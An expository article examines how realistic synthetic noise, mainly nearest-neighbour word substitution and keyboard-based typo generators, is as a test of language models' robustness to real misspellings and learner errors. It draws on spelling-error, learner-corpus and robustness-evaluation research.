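# How realistic are synthetic word substitutions as a test of language models' robustness to natural noise?

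## What is natural noise, and what would a realistic imitation of it be?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots and many translation systems run on such models, and the people who use them hit wrong keys, misspell words and write in languages they are still learning. To measure how much such errors hurt a model's performance, developers usually alter clean text and compare the model's answers to the original and altered versions. The test's usefulness depends on how closely the alterations resemble what people actually write.

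Take the sentence *The nurse gave me good advice on Tuesday* and four altered versions of it:

- a typing slip: *The nurse gave me good advive on Tuesday*
- a misspelling by sound: *The nerse gave me good advice on Tuesday*
- a learner's phrasing: *The nurse gave me a good advice in Tuesday*
- a nearest-neighbour substitution: *The nurse gave me good advice on Wednesday*

The writer of *advive* hit the key next to the right one. *Nerse* is a fair guess at the spelling from the sound of the word. The learner put an article before *advice*, which takes none, and wrote *in* instead of *on*. A program produced *Wednesday* by nearest-neighbour substitution, which replaces a word with the one whose embedding is closest to its own. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Days of the week appear in nearly the same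 contexts, so the program can easily swap one for another.

Natural noise means the errors and unusual phrasing that people produce without meaning to mislead a system. It includes an excited reviewer's *wooooow*, which is deliberate but harmless, and excludes a spammer's respelling of a word to get past a filter. Synthetic noise means changes that a program makes to clean text to imitate natural noise. Sperduti and Moreo (2026) point out in *Misspellings in natural language processing* that the two differ in how the text was produced, not in how it looks, since a program could also produce a misspelling such as *advive*. They add a hybrid category for real misspellings that a program has copied into other sentences.

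A perturbation is any change a tester makes to an input. A simple edit, such as swapping two random letters, is a perturbation made without using the tested model or having a person write text. An adversarial attack is a perturbation chosen because it makes the tested model fail. For example, a program that tries *advive*, *adivce* and *advicee* in turn and keeps whichever one produces a wrong answer carries out an attack, even though each string looks like an ordinary typo. An attack is expert-designed when specialists built the search procedure or wrote the examples to expose failures.

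Robustness is what all these tests try to measure. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, give a definition that covers most uses of the word. A model f has learned from inputs x with correct answers y, drawn from some distribution D. The tester then draws new pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′ and computes the

robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y′ ],

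the probability that the model's output on the new input matches the correct answer. D′ may consist of text that people wrote under other conditions, or of text that a program has perturbed. The formula is the same either way, which makes it easy to forget that the two kinds of D′ may give different results.

### Slips and misspellings

Research on real spelling errors is much older than language models, because designers of spelling correctors needed it. Kukich's *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992) surveys three decades of this research. It separates typographic errors, where the writer knows the spelling but mistypes it (*teh* for *the*), from cognitive errors, where the writer doesn't know the spelling (*recieve*). Phonetic errors, such as *abiss* for *abyss*, are a special class of cognitive error. Linguists similarly distinguish errors, which come from a lack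 of knowledge, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. These distinctions are hard to apply to real text, because nobody can tell from the word *recieve* alone whether the writer didn't know the spelling or struck two keys in the wrong order.

Most misspellings are close to the intended word. *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (Damerau, 1964) describes a corrector built on the assumption that an unknown word contains at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or two swapped letters. According to Kukich, Damerau found that about 80% of misspelled words fit that description. Such words are now said to be at an edit distance of one from the intended word. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, counting a swap as one change.

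The 80% rule has held up well, with exceptions. *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* (Flor, Futagi and colleagues, 2015) annotated 26,412 misspellings in 3,000 TOEFL and GRE essays typed without a spelling checker. Among single-word misspellings that produced non-words, 83.15% of those by native speakers and 79.47% of those by non-native speakers were one edit away from the correct spelling. This small gap disappeared among essays with the same score, so the severity of a misspelling is related to writing skill rather than to the writer's first language. The table compares the paper's figures with those of older studies in Kukich's survey. A dash means that neither source gives a figure.

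| Text | Misspelled words | One edit from the target | Wrong first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency wire | 0.05% | – | – |
| Scientific and scholarly databases | 0.2% | 94% | 3.3% |
| Handwritten school essays | 2.5% | 69% | 7% |
| Timed examination essays | 2.74% | 80% | – |
| Typed telephone conversations of deaf users | 6% | – | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the rates for both sets of essays include wrong words that are in the dictionary, while those for the news wire, the databases and the conversations leave them out. The rate varies more than a hundredfold between edited news and live conversation, and the kinds of error differ too. In the conversations, which Kukich had studied herself, 15% of misspellings had the wrong first letter, although designers of spelling correctors had long assumed that people get it right.

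Long words are harder to spell, but short words are far more common and hurried typing damages them too, so they can account for most of the errors in a text. Flor and colleagues found that writers of TOEFL essays with a middling score misspelled 4.3% of their six-letter words, 9.4% of their eight-letter words and 19% of their eleven-letter words. In Kukich's telephone conversations, however, over 63% of the errors fell in words of two to four letters, whereas in the scientific databases words of three and four letters accounted for only 9.2%. A program that picks words uniformly at random would match either pattern only by luck.

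Typing errors depend partly on the keyboard's layout. In a 1983 study described by Kukich, Grudin had six expert and eight novice typists copy magazine articles. Of the wrong-letter errors, 58% involved a neighbouring key, so a simulator limited to neighbouring keys would miss the other 42%. Most of the experts' errors were extra letters inserted by striking two keys at once, while most of the novices' errors were wrong letters. Both groups were more likely to replace a rare letter with a common one than the reverse. Typists also make spacing errors. In the telephone conversations, run-together words made up 13% of the non-words, and wrongly split words another 2%.

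Spelling errors based on sound have little to do with the keyboard. Mitton, whose 925 school essays supply the handwriting row of the table, found that 44% of all misspellings involved homophones, words that sound alike. In another study, ten people spelled 123 Dutch surnames from a recording, and 38% of their spellings were wrong but fitted the sound. Phonetic errors also tend to leave a word further from its correct form than slips do, so random one-letter edits reproduce neither the kind nor the size of these errors.

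### Errors that leave a correctly spelled word

In Mitton's essays, 40% of the misspellings were themselves English words, such as *he* for *her*, *arrive* for *arrived* and *my self* for *myself*. Flor and colleagues put the share at about 18%, but that is a minimum, because at that stage of the project their annotators marked such cases only when they noticed them. Their count also left out wrong prepositions, articles and inflections, which Mitton had partly included. Some of these errors are accidental. Peterson, another of Kukich's sources, estimated that up to about 16% of single-letter typing errors turn one valid word into another, depending on how many rare words the dictionary includes.

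Software has probably raised the proportion of errors that are real words. Kukich suspected in 1992 that spelling checkers were removing non-words from people's writing and leaving the wrong real words. Phone autocorrection can also introduce wrong words, because it replaces unknown strings with dictionary words unasked. When it picks the wrong one, no misspelling remains to warn the reader. Speech recognisers normally write words from their vocabulary, so a misheard phrase becomes correctly spelled words that nobody said. Sperduti and Moreo report an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which people read questions aloud for a machine to transcribe. The transcripts reduced the performance of question-answering models more than the errors people made when retyping the same questions.

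Language learners make another kind of substitution. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a learner who complains that travel by bus is "exspensive, bored and annoying". A spelling checker will catch *exspensive* but not *bored*, which should be *boring*.

Nearest-neighbour substitution also replaces one real word with another, but it chooses words that appear in similar contexts, whereas people confuse words that sound alike, look alike or, for learners, mean nearly the same thing. The two kinds of swap overlap, most of all in learners' choice of words. Still, people often write *there* for *their* and only occasionally make a context-based swap such as *Wednesday* for *Tuesday*.

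### What learners get wrong

Evidence on learners' English comes from learner corpora, which are collections of texts by people learning a language, often with the corrections marked. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, describes two that recur in robustness research. FCE holds 1,244 scripts from a Cambridge examination, about 531,000 words. NUCLE holds 1,397 argumentative essays by undergraduates in Singapore who needed support with their English, about 1.16 million words. Bryant and colleagues ran the same automatic classifier over the corrections in these two corpora, in Lang-8, from a website where users correct one another, and in Write & Improve, from an online writing tutor. The shares below are percentages of all corrections, based on their counts, with some of their narrower categories combined.

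| What the correction changes | FCE | Lang-8 | NUCLE | Write & Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and other determiners | 10.9 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Prepositions | 11.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Verb tense, form and agreement | 11.1 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| A wrong, missing or extra noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 14.9 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Singular or plural of nouns | 3.3 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
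| Spelling | 9.6 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Punctuation | 9.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 17.2 |

Articles, prepositions, verb forms and the choice of content words together make up 46% to 49% of the corrections in every corpus. About 60% of all corrections replace something, and the rest mostly add a missing word or delete an unnecessary one. An imitation that only replaces words therefore leaves out more than a third of learners' errors.

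Beyond that common core, the corpora differ, partly because of how annotators marked the errors. Bryant and colleagues suspect that NUCLE has so many noun-number errors because a 2013 competition had singled out that type, so annotators watched for it. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* reports that the competition's five chosen error types made up 35% of the errors in the training essays and 47% in the test essays. The measured distribution of learner errors therefore depends as much on the choice of corpus as on the learners.

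The mix of error types also changes with the writer's skill. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, counted errors per 10,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). They found 1,561 in texts by beginners, 504 in texts by advanced learners, 401 in essays by native English-speaking students, and between 147 and 209 on ordinary websites. Determiners, verbs and prepositions accounted for 38% of the beginners' errors and punctuation for 16%. For the native students, the figures were 16% and 38%. Reducing the number of errors in simulated beginner English therefore does not produce the English of an advanced learner, let alone that of a native speaker.

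These counts also depend on annotators' judgement. The two experts who checked the websites for Flachs and colleagues often disagreed about which sentences contained an error. Their agreement was 0.39 for one group of sites and 0.44 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flor's annotators reached 0.85 on whether a word was misspelled. The spelling figures are therefore more reliable than the grammar figures, and the realism of a simulator fitted to the grammar figures is uncertain too.

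### Why testers imitate noise

Testers need synthetic noise mainly because suitable natural noise is hard to get. Sperduti and Moreo give scarcity as the main reason for this difficulty. One team in Kukich's survey had to search 44 million words of news text to gather about 25,000 misspellings with a single possible correction. Social media and chat contain more errors, but a benchmark needs particular errors in particular tasks, and most sentences people write contain none of those errors.

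Real noisy text also rarely comes with a clean version that is identical except for the errors. Without one, a tester cannot tell whether a model failed because of the misspellings or because of something else in the text. Flor and colleagues found that weaker writers misspell more and also use slightly shorter words, so essays with many misspellings differ from clean ones in other ways too.

The last obstacle is the label, the correct answer against which the tester scores the model. Learner corpora supply a twin, the corrected text, but nobody has added a question and answer, or a German translation, to each essay. FCE includes examination marks, but these are useful for little besides research on automatic marking. A tester who perturbs an existing benchmark gets noise, twin and label at once by running a script. However, the label carries over only if the perturbation has meaning preservation,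 that is, if the altered text still means the same as the original.

Some methods fall between natural and synthetic noise. Ravichander and colleagues had people retype questions without letting them go back to fix mistakes. The errors were real, and each question still had its clean original and its label. This method takes human labour, and it captures the errors people make when copying. Kukich warns that people composing a message, who have to think as well as type, may make quite different errors and at different rates. Other researchers collect a modest amount of human data and build a simulator from it. *KeySense* (2026), which describes a system for typing with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, reports that real error data were sparse and uneven. It therefore fits a statistical model, for each letter, of where people's fingertips land around the key, adds accidental touches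 from resting fingers, and generates as many errors as needed to train its language model.

### Three tests of realism

"Realistic" can mean at least three things when a tester applies it to synthetic noise, and each calls for different evidence.

One is the frequency test, which requires the imitation to match natural noise in the kinds of errors and their frequencies. Brill and Moore, who worked on spelling correction at Microsoft Research, describe the ideal with an error model P(s | w), the probability that a person who means the word w writes the string s. If w is *the*, the probability should be very high for *the* itself, relatively high for *teh*, and extremely low for *hippopotamus*. A perfect simulator would draw its errors with the same probabilities as people do. It would need both the right mixture of errors and the right noise rate, which is the share of words that the perturbation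 changes. A simulator can get the mixture right and the rate wrong, or distort the mixture on purpose. The *KeySense* designers aimed for a roughly even spread over edit distances so that their model would see hard cases as well as easy ones. This is sensible for training, but if the examination essays are representative, it would not match real typing, because about 80% of the non-words in those essays are one edit from the intended word.

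In the reader test, people judge whether the altered text looks like something a person would write and whether it still means the same as the original. *The nurse gave me good advice on Wednesday* looks natural but changes the original meaning. If the benchmark question is which day the nurse gave advice, a model that answers "Wednesday" has read its input correctly but is marked wrong. This also happens in practice, as Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a significant portion of the texts produced by several common perturbation methods do not keep their original label, although the methods rely on the label staying the same.

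The model test asks whether models respond to the synthetic noise as they do to natural noise. Its strictest form is predictive validity, how well a score on synthetic noise forecasts the score on natural noise. Here the text itself need not fool anyone. A crude edit would pass if it lowered every model's score by the same amount as real errors do, or at least ranked the models in the same order. Wang and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had explored this link relatively little. Comparisons of this kind use a few standard measures:

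- Accuracy drop is the percentage of correct answers on clean text minus the percentage on noisy text, so a fall from 80% to 72% is a drop of 8 points.
- F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's output that is correct, with recall R, the share of the correct material that the model found, as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
- BLEU scores a translation, usually from 0 to 100, by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation, and takes points off for translations that are too short.

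An imitation can pass one of the three tests and fail another. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator that follows the layout of each language's keyboard. Readers were shown 15 English sentences with MulTypo's typos and 15 with the same kinds of edit made without regard to the keyboard. On average, they judged 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. MulTypo therefore does well on the reader test in English, at least against a weak alternative, but in Arabic readers saw no significant difference. The English sentences had noise rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, as did the benchmarks used to test 18 language models, whereas writers under examination pressure misspell fewer than 3% of their words. At 40% or 70%, the individual typos may be realistic, but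 almost nobody produces text with so many of them.

MulTypo deliberately gives up a little realism in its errors to keep the labels correct. It never alters numbers, whether in digits or in words, because a typo in a quantity could change the answer to an arithmetic problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real typists do make mistakes in numbers.

Korean typos that disrupt human readers do not always do much harm to language models' performance. Korean script groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so a typo can occur inside a block. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated five kinds of typing error, which by their check cover the large majority of real Korean input errors, and inserted them into the questions of a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When errors inside the blocks affected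 a quarter of the syllables, one of the four models lost as much as 10 points of accuracy. Deleting a quarter of the spaces left all four models close to their clean scores, although Lee and Lee describe text without spaces as disruptive for human readers. They suggest that tokenization, which cuts text into units for processing, partly recovers the missing word boundaries. Missing spaces are a real and common error, but ranking typos by how much they bother readers would greatly overestimate the effect of missing spaces on these models.

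## What does nearest-neighbour word substitution do to a text?

Nearest-neighbour substitution is one of the easiest ways to perturb whole words. It needs only a table of word embeddings, and several are free to download. The altered text usually contains no misspellings, but the substitutions damage its meaning and grammar. How badly they do so depends on which words the table places close together.

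### The procedure

A program that perturbs a text in this way works through four steps:

1. Pick a fixed share of the words at random, for example a quarter.
2. Look up the embedding of each picked word. A word that is missing from the table has to stay as it is.
3. Compute how similar that embedding is to the embedding of every other word in the table.
4. Replace the picked word with the most similar other word.

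The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, each a list of n numbers:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²).

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but the invented ones below have three.

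| Word | Embedding | Similarity to *Tuesday* | Similarity to *Tuseday* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | (4, 1, 0) | – | 0.94 |
| Wednesday | (4, 2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Tuseday | (4, 0, 1) | 0.94 | – |
| weekend | (2, 3, 0) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| nurse | (0, 1, 4) | 0.06 | 0.24 |

For *Tuesday* and *Wednesday*, the top of the fraction is 4×4 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 18. The lengths are √17 ≈ 4.12 and √20 ≈ 4.47, so the cosine is 18 / 18.44 ≈ 0.98. No other word in the table has a higher cosine with *Tuesday*, so the program replaces it with *Wednesday*. At a noise rate of 25%, the program replaces two words in the eight-word sentence *The nurse gave me good advice on Tuesday*, so one more word would change.

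The last column shows that the nearest-neighbour relation isn't always mutual. The word closest to the misspelling *Tuseday* is *Tuesday*, but the word closest to *Tuesday* is *Wednesday*. A table can therefore contain many misspellings, each with its correct form as its nearest neighbour, without the program ever writing one.

Each word has a single embedding, so it gets the same substitute in every sentence. *Forces* gets the same replacement in a physics textbook as in a war report. The program also replaces words that have no close neighbour, since some word is always the closest. Some adversarial attacks search through several neighbours for one that makes the model fail, but the simple method always takes the nearest.

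### What the neighbours are

Like *Tuesday* and *Wednesday*, many other words have similar embeddings but different meanings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the closest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a popular set of embeddings. The second row of the table shows the neighbours after a correction, described below, that pushes antonyms apart.

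| Embeddings | *east* | *expensive* | *British* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | American, Australian, Britain, European, England |
| GloVe after counter-fitting | eastward, eastern, easterly | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

With plain GloVe, the program would harmlessly turn *expensive* into *pricey*, but it would also change the meaning of a text by turning *east* into *west* and *British* into *American*. *Are you tough enough?* (2018), which tested reading-comprehension systems, found that *up* and *down* are each other's nearest neighbours in GloVe, with a cosine of 0.85. To build questions that kept their meaning, the paper abandoned such embeddings. It took candidates from a dictionary of synonyms and from embeddings that depend on context, and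 people checked and corrected the results.

The table shows how common each kind of neighbour is, which examples such as *up* and *down* can't. Its counts come from *A Minimally Supervised Approach for Synonym Extraction with Word Embeddings*, for which Leeuwenberg, Vela and colleagues (2016) looked up the nearest neighbours of 150 randomly chosen English words and sorted them by hand. The table merges a few of their categories, and the published counts add up to 149.

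| Relation to the original word | Nearest neighbours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 29 | masking / obscuring |
| Related in some other way | 27 | head-on / three-vehicle |
| Plural, other inflection or derived word | 23 | figuring / figured |
| Member of the same category | 15 | sunday / saturday |
| Name | 15 | consort / margherete |
| No clear relation | 13 | gat / por |
| Abbreviation or spelling variant | 8 | commander / cmdr |
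| Word that often stands beside it | 7 | dragon / lantern |
| More specific or more general word | 7 | swimsuit / bikini |
| Opposite or strong contrast | 3 | rambunctious / well-behaved |
| Foreign word | 2 | inhumation / éventualité |

Only the synonyms and spelling variants, 37 words or about a quarter, are fairly unlikely to change the meaning. Inflected forms mostly keep the meaning but break the grammar. Opposites are rarer than the usual examples suggest, probably because most words have no opposite and a random draw from a vocabulary yields mostly uncommon words. Words like *up* and *good* appear far more often in running text than *rambunctious*, so the share of reversed meanings may well be higher there.

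Leeuwenberg and colleagues used CBoW embeddings trained on 150 million words of news. With the best settings for each method, 8.6% of CBoW's nearest neighbours were synonyms according to the dictionary WordNet, compared with 6.7% for GloVe embeddings trained on the same text. Both figures are too low, since WordNet omits many synonyms that a person would accept, but the comparison gives no reason to expect GloVe's neighbours to be safer substitutes than those in the table.

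An obvious remedy is to replace a word only when its neighbour is very similar. Leeuwenberg and colleagues tried this and found that a higher cosine threshold did not raise the share of synonyms at all. What worked better was to compare the nearest neighbour with the runners-up. They divided its cosine by the sum of the cosines of the ten nearest words:

relative similarity(w, v) = cos(w, v) / Σ cos(w, c), summed over the ten words c nearest to w.

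If all ten neighbours are equally close, each scores 0.10. *Saturday* scores low as a neighbour of *Sunday* because the other five days of the week are also close, whereas a true synonym tends to stand out from the rest of the list. But inflected forms and opposites also tend to stand out, so this filter would accept *down* as a substitute for *up* as readily as it would accept a synonym.

### Misspellings among the neighbours

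Embeddings trained on online posts include the misspellings in those posts. *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018) relied on this. In embeddings trained on social-media posts about medicines, three misspellings of one drug's name were among the 20 terms most similar to it. The drug's generic name was also close to it, so even in these embeddings a program can't assume that a word's neighbour is a misspelling.

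The most detailed measurements start with a misspelling and check whether its nearest neighbour is the correct word. Nguyen and Grieve (2020), in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, trained embeddings on Reddit comments and on tweets from London, using a method that ignores how words are spelled. For common misspellings such as *existance*, the nearest neighbour was the correct form 57% of the time on Reddit and 63% on Twitter. The figures were 52% and 30% for swapped letters, as in *myslef*, 13% and 14% for adjacent-key errors, as in *intetesting*, and 2% and 1% for lengthened words, such as *andddddd*. These results cover only spellings that occurred at least 20 times in both collections, which excludes most one-off slips.

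A substitution test goes in the opposite direction, from the correct word to its nearest neighbour, so it produces a misspelling only if that misspelling is closer to the correct word than every synonym, inflection and member of the same category. The figures from Nguyen and Grieve don't show how often this would happen, but they suggest which misspellings the test could produce. Spellings that many people share lie close to the correct word, while typing slips lie further away or are missing altogether.

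GloVe embeddings trained on a huge web crawl are less orderly. In *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction*, Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen (2024) built a spelling corrector on an idea from a 2018 blog post by Ed Rushton. Rushton found that a misspelling's nearest neighbours were mostly other misspellings, of the same word or its synonyms, rather than the correct word as he had expected. This may be because edited text has almost no errors, which would pull correctly spelled words together and leave misspellings near each other. The GloVe table that Zelch and colleagues used lacked many typos, even with two million entries. Their corrector fixed 9 of the 63 errors in one set of 200 search queries.

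Taking spelling into account doesn't make an embedding's neighbours resemble human errors. FastText builds a word's embedding partly from the letter sequences inside it. Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, list the neighbours of *color* in FastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Apart from *colour*, they are strings such as *$color*, *color#ff* and *barcolor*, which are fragments of web pages and computer code. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, added a training task that uses a large set of misspellings to bring each one close to its correct form. A tester with such a set could insert the misspellings into the text directly, without using embeddings.

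### Pushing antonyms apart

Counter-fitting is the best-known repair for embeddings that confuse opposites. It starts from finished embeddings and a list of known synonyms and antonyms, and moves the embeddings to reduce a cost with three parts. In Mrkšić and colleagues' version, the distance between two words is d = 1 − cos, and a prime marks an embedding after the move:

- Antonym repulsion adds up max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)) over all antonym pairs.
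- Synonym attraction adds up d(u′, w′) over all synonym pairs.
- Preservation adds up max(0, d(v′, x′) − d(v, x)) over words v and x that were close neighbours to begin with.

*Up* and *down* have a cosine of 0.85, so they start at a distance of 0.15 and add 0.85 to the first sum. They add nothing once their embeddings are at right angles. The third sum grows when words that began as neighbours move apart, and this preserves most of what the embeddings recorded about other words. The three sums had equal weight. With 12,802 antonym pairs, 31,828 synonym pairs and a vocabulary of about 76,000 words, the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop.

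Mrkšić and colleagues tested counter-fitting on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. It raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.67 between two human raters. For another set of embeddings, already adjusted for similarity, it raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.74. Among the word pairs whose similarity this second set had most overestimated, counter-fitting corrected *sunset* and *sunrise*, *south* and *north*, and *go* and *come*, but not *groom* and *bride* or *dinner* and *breakfast*.

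The last of these pairs shows a limit of the method for substitution tests. *Dinner* and *breakfast* are not opposites, and neither are *Wednesday* and *Tuesday*, so a list of antonyms may not include either pair. The method can also produce ungrammatical substitutions. It changes the nearest neighbour of *British* from *American* to *Brits*, which would give *the Brits government*. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) refined the technique by also taking account of nearby words in the vector space when moving each pair, but it still relies on lists of synonyms and antonyms.

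Later work on word substitution often restricts the candidates further. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows only the eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and only those within a fixed distance, so a word without a good substitute stays unchanged. It also bases the candidates on the original sentence alone. The attack it builds on could replace the same word several times, and a series of small changes can end far from the original word.

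### Candidates from a masked language model

Even with these repairs, *forces* gets the same substitute in a physics textbook as it does anywhere else. To choose a substitute that depends on context, a program has to use the rest of the sentence. A masked language model can do this because it is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. If *Tuesday* is hidden in *The nurse gave me good advice on Tuesday*, the model's predictions might include *Wednesday*, but also *nutrition* and *breastfeeding*. All three fit the sentence, but none means *Tuesday*.

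*Double Perturbation* (2021) uses this method to produce natural-sounding variants of a test sentence. The program replaces one token at a time, up to a maximum of k, and checks naturalness with a language model's score. The paper explicitly allows the variants to differ in meaning from the original. In a second step, the program swaps a word in a variant for a synonym and compares the tested model's predictions before and after the swap. This comparison doesn't require the original sentence's correct answer to hold for the variant, so the change in meaning does no harm. It would in an ordinary robustness test, which scores the model's prediction on the variant against that answer.

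### A test on reading comprehension

The fullest trial of simple nearest-neighbour substitution is in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2020). Wu and colleagues gave models a paragraph and a question whose answer was a phrase in the paragraph. The questions came from two benchmarks, SQuAD and the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA. They tested two leading models of the time, BERT and BiDAF, an older design that they combined with context-dependent embeddings called ELMo. Both are far weaker than current language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

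Wu and colleagues perturbed the paragraphs in three ways and always left the answer itself intact:

- They replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe.
- They replaced 25% of the characters with Unicode symbols that look the same to a human reader.
- They had a translation-based program paraphrase every sentence that did not contain the answer.

The character edits substitute look-alike symbols, which phishers and spammers use to get past filters but no one types by accident. Wu and colleagues based the 25% rate on an earlier study of scrambled text, in which performance had levelled off at about that point, rather than on real writing. The rate is roughly nine times the share of misspelled words in the timed examination essays that Flor and colleagues annotated.

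One of their examples is a sentence about macroscopic and microscopic forces in statistical mechanics. The program changed *microscopic* to *insects*, one of two occurrences of *forces* to *troops*, and *described* to *referred*. Each replacement is a plausible neighbour of the original word in some context, but none fits here. The sentence now contains the phrase "insects conservative troops", which resembles neither a typist's error nor a learner's.

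Wu and colleagues had people check whether a random sample of 100 perturbed SQuAD paragraphs had kept their meaning. The meaning survived word substitution in 65% of cases, although the annotators noted that the sentences were often ungrammatical, and it survived paraphrasing in 83%. The annotators could not tell the look-alike symbols from the originals. Because the sample was small, the 65% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. A change in meaning does not always make the label wrong, because the answer phrase was still in the paragraph. But the words that link the answer to the question could be replaced. If a swap turned *female* into *male* in a passage about Marie Curie, the text would no longer support the question of which prize she was the first female recipient of.

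Despite this damage, the substitutions had little effect on the models' scores. Models trained on clean text made the most errors on look-alike symbols, fewer on substituted words and fewest on paraphrases. Training on perturbed paragraphs helped against the symbols, but Wu and colleagues saw no statistically significant results for words and paraphrases. They concluded that changing a quarter of the words was "not aggressive enough". Another explanation is that a model can often find the answer by matching a few words of the question to the sentence containing the answer, and three-quarters of the words were unchanged. On SQuAD, BERT made fewer errors than the ELMo-based model under every perturbation. When Wu and colleagues tested the same model on both benchmarks, it made more errors on TriviaQA.

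Word substitution stood out in one respect, the models' confidence in their wrong answers. The models output a probability for each word of being the first or last word of the answer. Wu and colleagues computed

confidence = 1 − (H(start) + H(end)) / 2,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to run from 0, when a single word has all the probability, to 1, when every word is equally likely. Among models trained on perturbed text, word substitution led to the largest number of high-confidence errors. They recommend it on these grounds to anyone who wants to mislead a model convincingly.

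That recommendation goes further than the evidence. The finding concerns models trained on perturbed paragraphs, and that training may partly explain their high confidence. BERT was also highly confident (above 0.8) in its wrong answers on look-alike symbols after training on fully perturbed data, but its confidence in them ranged from 0 to 1 after training on clean or half-perturbed data. BERT's confidence scores are approximate, because the software reported probabilities only for the words it had chosen, and Wu and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other words. Still, high confidence is plausible for substituted words, because *troops* is an ordinary word and gives a model little sign that anything is wrong, while a string of strange symbols is unlike anything in normal text.

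The largest effect in the paper came from a method that does use the model's outputs. Wu and colleagues deleted each word of a paragraph in turn to see which deletions most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer or raised its confidence in a wrong one. They then set the paraphrasing program to avoid the five most important words. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, this lowered the F1 score from 89.96 to 84.55. The method is an adversarial attack by the definitions used here, so the 5.4-point drop does not estimate the effect of ordinary rewording.

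Part of that drop may come from paraphrases that remove the information needed to answer the question. In the published example, the question is who led the Broncos, an American football team, with 105 receptions. In the original, Demaryius Thomas did so. The paraphrase has him "leading a team of 1,304 yards and six touchdowns" and omits the receptions. The model switched its answer to another player, and Wu and colleagues counted this as an error. The 83% rate of preserved meaning comes from ordinary paraphrases, and a program that must avoid the most important words is likely to preserve meaning less often.

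Wu and colleagues did not test any text with real human errors, so their results cannot show whether any of the three perturbations predicts performance on natural noise. They named "more natural perturbations" as future work.

### Learners' choice of words

Language learners replace one real word with another far more often than typists do, so their writing is the natural noise that nearest-neighbour substitution is most likely to imitate. Some of their errors come from confusing words that look or sound alike. *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (2025) gives the example "tried to kid the mosquito", where the writer meant *kill*. *Kid* and *kill* appear in different contexts, so there is no reason to expect embeddings to place them next to each other.

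Other confusions come from the learner's first language. The Chinese verb *kàn* can mean *see*, *look*, *read* or *watch*, so a Chinese speaker may write *I like to look movies*. *Correcting Semantic Collocation Errors with L1-induced Paraphrases* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) measured how common this is among 2,747 collocation errors (word combinations that native speakers would not use) from NUCLE, the corpus of essays by students in Singapore, most of whom spoke Chinese. For each error, a program checked four possible links between the wrong phrase and its correction.

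| Link between the wrong phrase and the correction | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They share a Chinese translation | 1,016 | 37% |
| Their spelling is similar | 154 | 5.6% |
| They are synonyms in WordNet | 74 | 2.7% |
| They sound the same | 2 | 0.1% |

The counts imply that at least 1,611 of the errors, well over half, had none of the four links. The true number could be higher because some errors may have more than one link. The translations came from an automatic alignment of Chinese and English news, which misses some links and includes some false ones. The program also established only that a link existed, not that it had caused the error.

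Embedding neighbours may match learners' errors more often than the 2.7% for synonyms suggests, because a neighbour need not be a synonym in WordNet. An embedding table could easily replace *provide* with *give*, one of the errors that Dahlmeier and Ng trace to Chinese. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues counted how often a learner's wrong word is the nearest neighbour of the right one. A corpus like NUCLE lists the wrong and right words side by side, so a tester could easily make this count by checking whether each right word's nearest neighbour is what the learner wrote.

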